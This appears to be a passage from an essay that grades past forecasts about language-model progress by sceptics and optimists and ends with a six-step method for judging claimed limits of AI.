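- He said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for Gemini was so unrealistic that somebody should lose their job over it. Gemini reached 750 million.
- He said that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no realistic buyer. It sold for $60 billion.

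These errors are weak evidence about the limits of language models. A company can grow quickly by selling a product with a permanent flaw, and it can go bankrupt while the technology improves, as Luu also notes.

His forecasts about capability were no better, and two from 2024 were wrong about both the outcome and the cause. In one, he argued that hallucination rates would never improve and that this would keep models at their 2024 level. Luu objected at the time that a program could run a model's code and send it back to the model until it passed its tests, and coding tools now do this. In the other, quoted by the Hacker News commenter simianwords, Zitron said he saw "no signs" that the transformer design could do significantly more than it already did. Models that write out long chains of reasoning came out later that year.

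Luu got a list of predictions from ChatGPT, then read the original posts and removed predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true, so the sample isn't random. Luu also expects the review to contain errors. Still, bias against sceptics probably doesn't explain the result, because Luu has been just as hard on optimists. Supporters of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy on a set of predictions that Luu scored at 7 per cent.

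Nor does Zitron's record discredit other sceptics. *A Bear Case*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, is a more careful example. In it, Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicts that language models will be very useful tools by the 2030s but that general intelligence will need a different approach. Several of the more specific predictions in *A Bear Case* can now be checked, at least in part:

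- Reinforcement learning won't carry over in any meaningful way to fields where answers are hard to check. This looks reasonable so far, since the most dramatic progress has been in mathematics.
- Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025. That was too optimistic by several months, an unusual way for a sceptic to be wrong.
- Each model from GPT-5 to GPT-6 will bring only small improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". This is hard to square with GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems. But Ruthenis was assuming that each new number would mean a far larger model, and OpenAI hasn't published the sizes.
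- Reports of models making discoveries on their own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The dispute over the enzyme system fits this prediction, but the machine-checked proofs fit it badly.

Ruthenis also expected that models wouldn't "solve" mathematics, and warned that the other predictions might not hold if they did. Models have since solved several famous problems, but Astra solved only two of the 68 problems in Epoch's official run, and Ruthenis didn't say how much would count as solving mathematics. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis called rapid progress "indisputable" but was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to general intelligence. Ruthenis still gave them about a 20 per cent chance of transforming the world.

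In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. His first prediction for 2026 is that general intelligence won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubts that many people would publicly disagree. A prediction that few people dispute can be correct and still provide little evidence of the forecaster's judgement.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a nearly certain event a 99 per cent probability scores 0.0001 when it happens, and averaging in many such forecasts will hide several bad mistakes. For this reason, Luu refused to give Zitron credit for predicting that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money.

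How a prediction is scored also depends on its wording. One reader marked Marcus wrong for predicting "no massive advance" in 2024, because OpenAI had finished a much stronger model by the end of that year, though the public couldn't use it yet. The same reader marked him right that hallucinations would have no robust solution. Marcus complained that the reader had invented a definition of profits to mark another of his predictions wrong.

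Bets with written terms reduce such arguments. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and he gave Marcus odds of ten to one. Three of the tasks call for work that could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, so AI must do at least one of those to reach eight. Marcus wrote that at the end of 2025 no system had done more than four of the ten, "or maybe any". Someone still has to judge whether a task has been done, as his range of zero to four shows.

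Optimists have mixed records too. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, "frighteningly accurate". But *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and others published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, was too fast by their own later estimates. They put progress at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, a figure that mostly reflects benchmark scores and the building of data centres. They also estimated that the speed-up of research from using AI was only 17 per cent of what they had expected by then.

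*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that the blogger's mid-January forecasts for the length of programming tasks models would be able to complete half the time already looked too low by early March. The blogger had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into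 a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided in the summer that this was clearly wrong, and then found the evidence more ambiguous.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades every forecast it makes. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, which is a score of 57 per cent if the partly right ones get half credit. That is much lower than Marcus's 16 out of 17, but the two scores can only be meaningfully compared if the questions were equally hard.

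Broadly, these records show that experts have underestimated how fast models would improve on tests, while the boldest optimists have overestimated how soon that progress would change the work of AI researchers. A claimed limit on answering test questions therefore deserves more suspicion than a claimed limit on doing whole jobs.

### Wide error bars

Carlini advises taking the possibilities of success and failure seriously. He wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years of March 2025, models outperformed experts at most or even all economically valuable mental work. He also wouldn't be surprised if, after five years, they were cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. He thinks something in between is more likely than either.

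He has reason to be humble, because he dismissed language models for years. In 2021 he thought that training models to predict the next token would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. When Google's PaLM explained jokes, he asked when it would do something useful.

His case for rapid growth is that some technologies help build their successors. Engineers use today's computers to design faster ones, and developers can use today's models to produce training material for the next. He wrote that he would become much more sceptical if nobody showed this working within a year or two. Developers have since shown it working at large scale, using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He also wrote that creating new knowledge was perhaps the last thing models might not be able to do, and they have now done it in mathematics.

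His case for a plateau comes from the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1 per cent in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four, to about 4 per cent. Someone extrapolating from that growth could have expected bases on Mars, but the share halved within about five years and never recovered. Rockets still worked as well as before, but there was less money for them. Progress in language models could also stop for lack of money, even if nothing in the method limits it, and a forecast has to allow for that.

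Wide uncertainty has a weakness, because a forecast that anything might happen can't be wrong. Carlini partly avoids this by putting a number, about 70 per cent, on the chance that models will solve a certain kind of task within a year or two. The tasks are ones a critic names that people find trivial and that the critic is sure no model will solve in the near future. Uncertainty about AI as a whole also doesn't require equal uncertainty about every fault. Someone can have no idea whether general intelligence is near and still be confident that no model can recall a birthday that was never in its training text.

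### Judging a newly claimed limit

Suppose a critic claims that language models will never play a new board game well after only reading the rules, one of the possible limits on Carlini's list. Readers can judge a claim like this in six steps:

1. **Pin down the claim.** Find out whether it covers every possible machine, models trained mainly to predict human text, or only the models now on sale. Decide whether practice games count as a change of method. If they do, a model that learns by playing itself a million times doesn't refute the critic.
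2. **Ask for the cause.** "It fails today" is an observation. "It can't keep track of the board" is a cause, and somebody can test it by giving the model a program that stores the position. If there is a proof, check that its assumptions fit the way people use the system.
3. **Fix a test and a date.** For example, the critic might predict that at the end of 2028 the best model will still lose most of its games against beginners who have read the same rules, across 20 games that nobody has published. Beginners are needed for comparison, since people also play new games badly.
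4. **Set a starting estimate from history, and keep it loose.** Past dismissals justify some doubt about the critic. They don't justify near-certainty in either direction.
5. **Follow the fault through several generations of models.** Use new games each time, and find out whether developers were trying to fix the problem. A score that rises steadily should quickly lower the estimate that the limit is lasting. A flat score should raise it, but only a little if nobody was working on it.
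6. **Write down a probability and what would change it.** When the date comes, score the forecast as it was written, including any part that now looks foolish.
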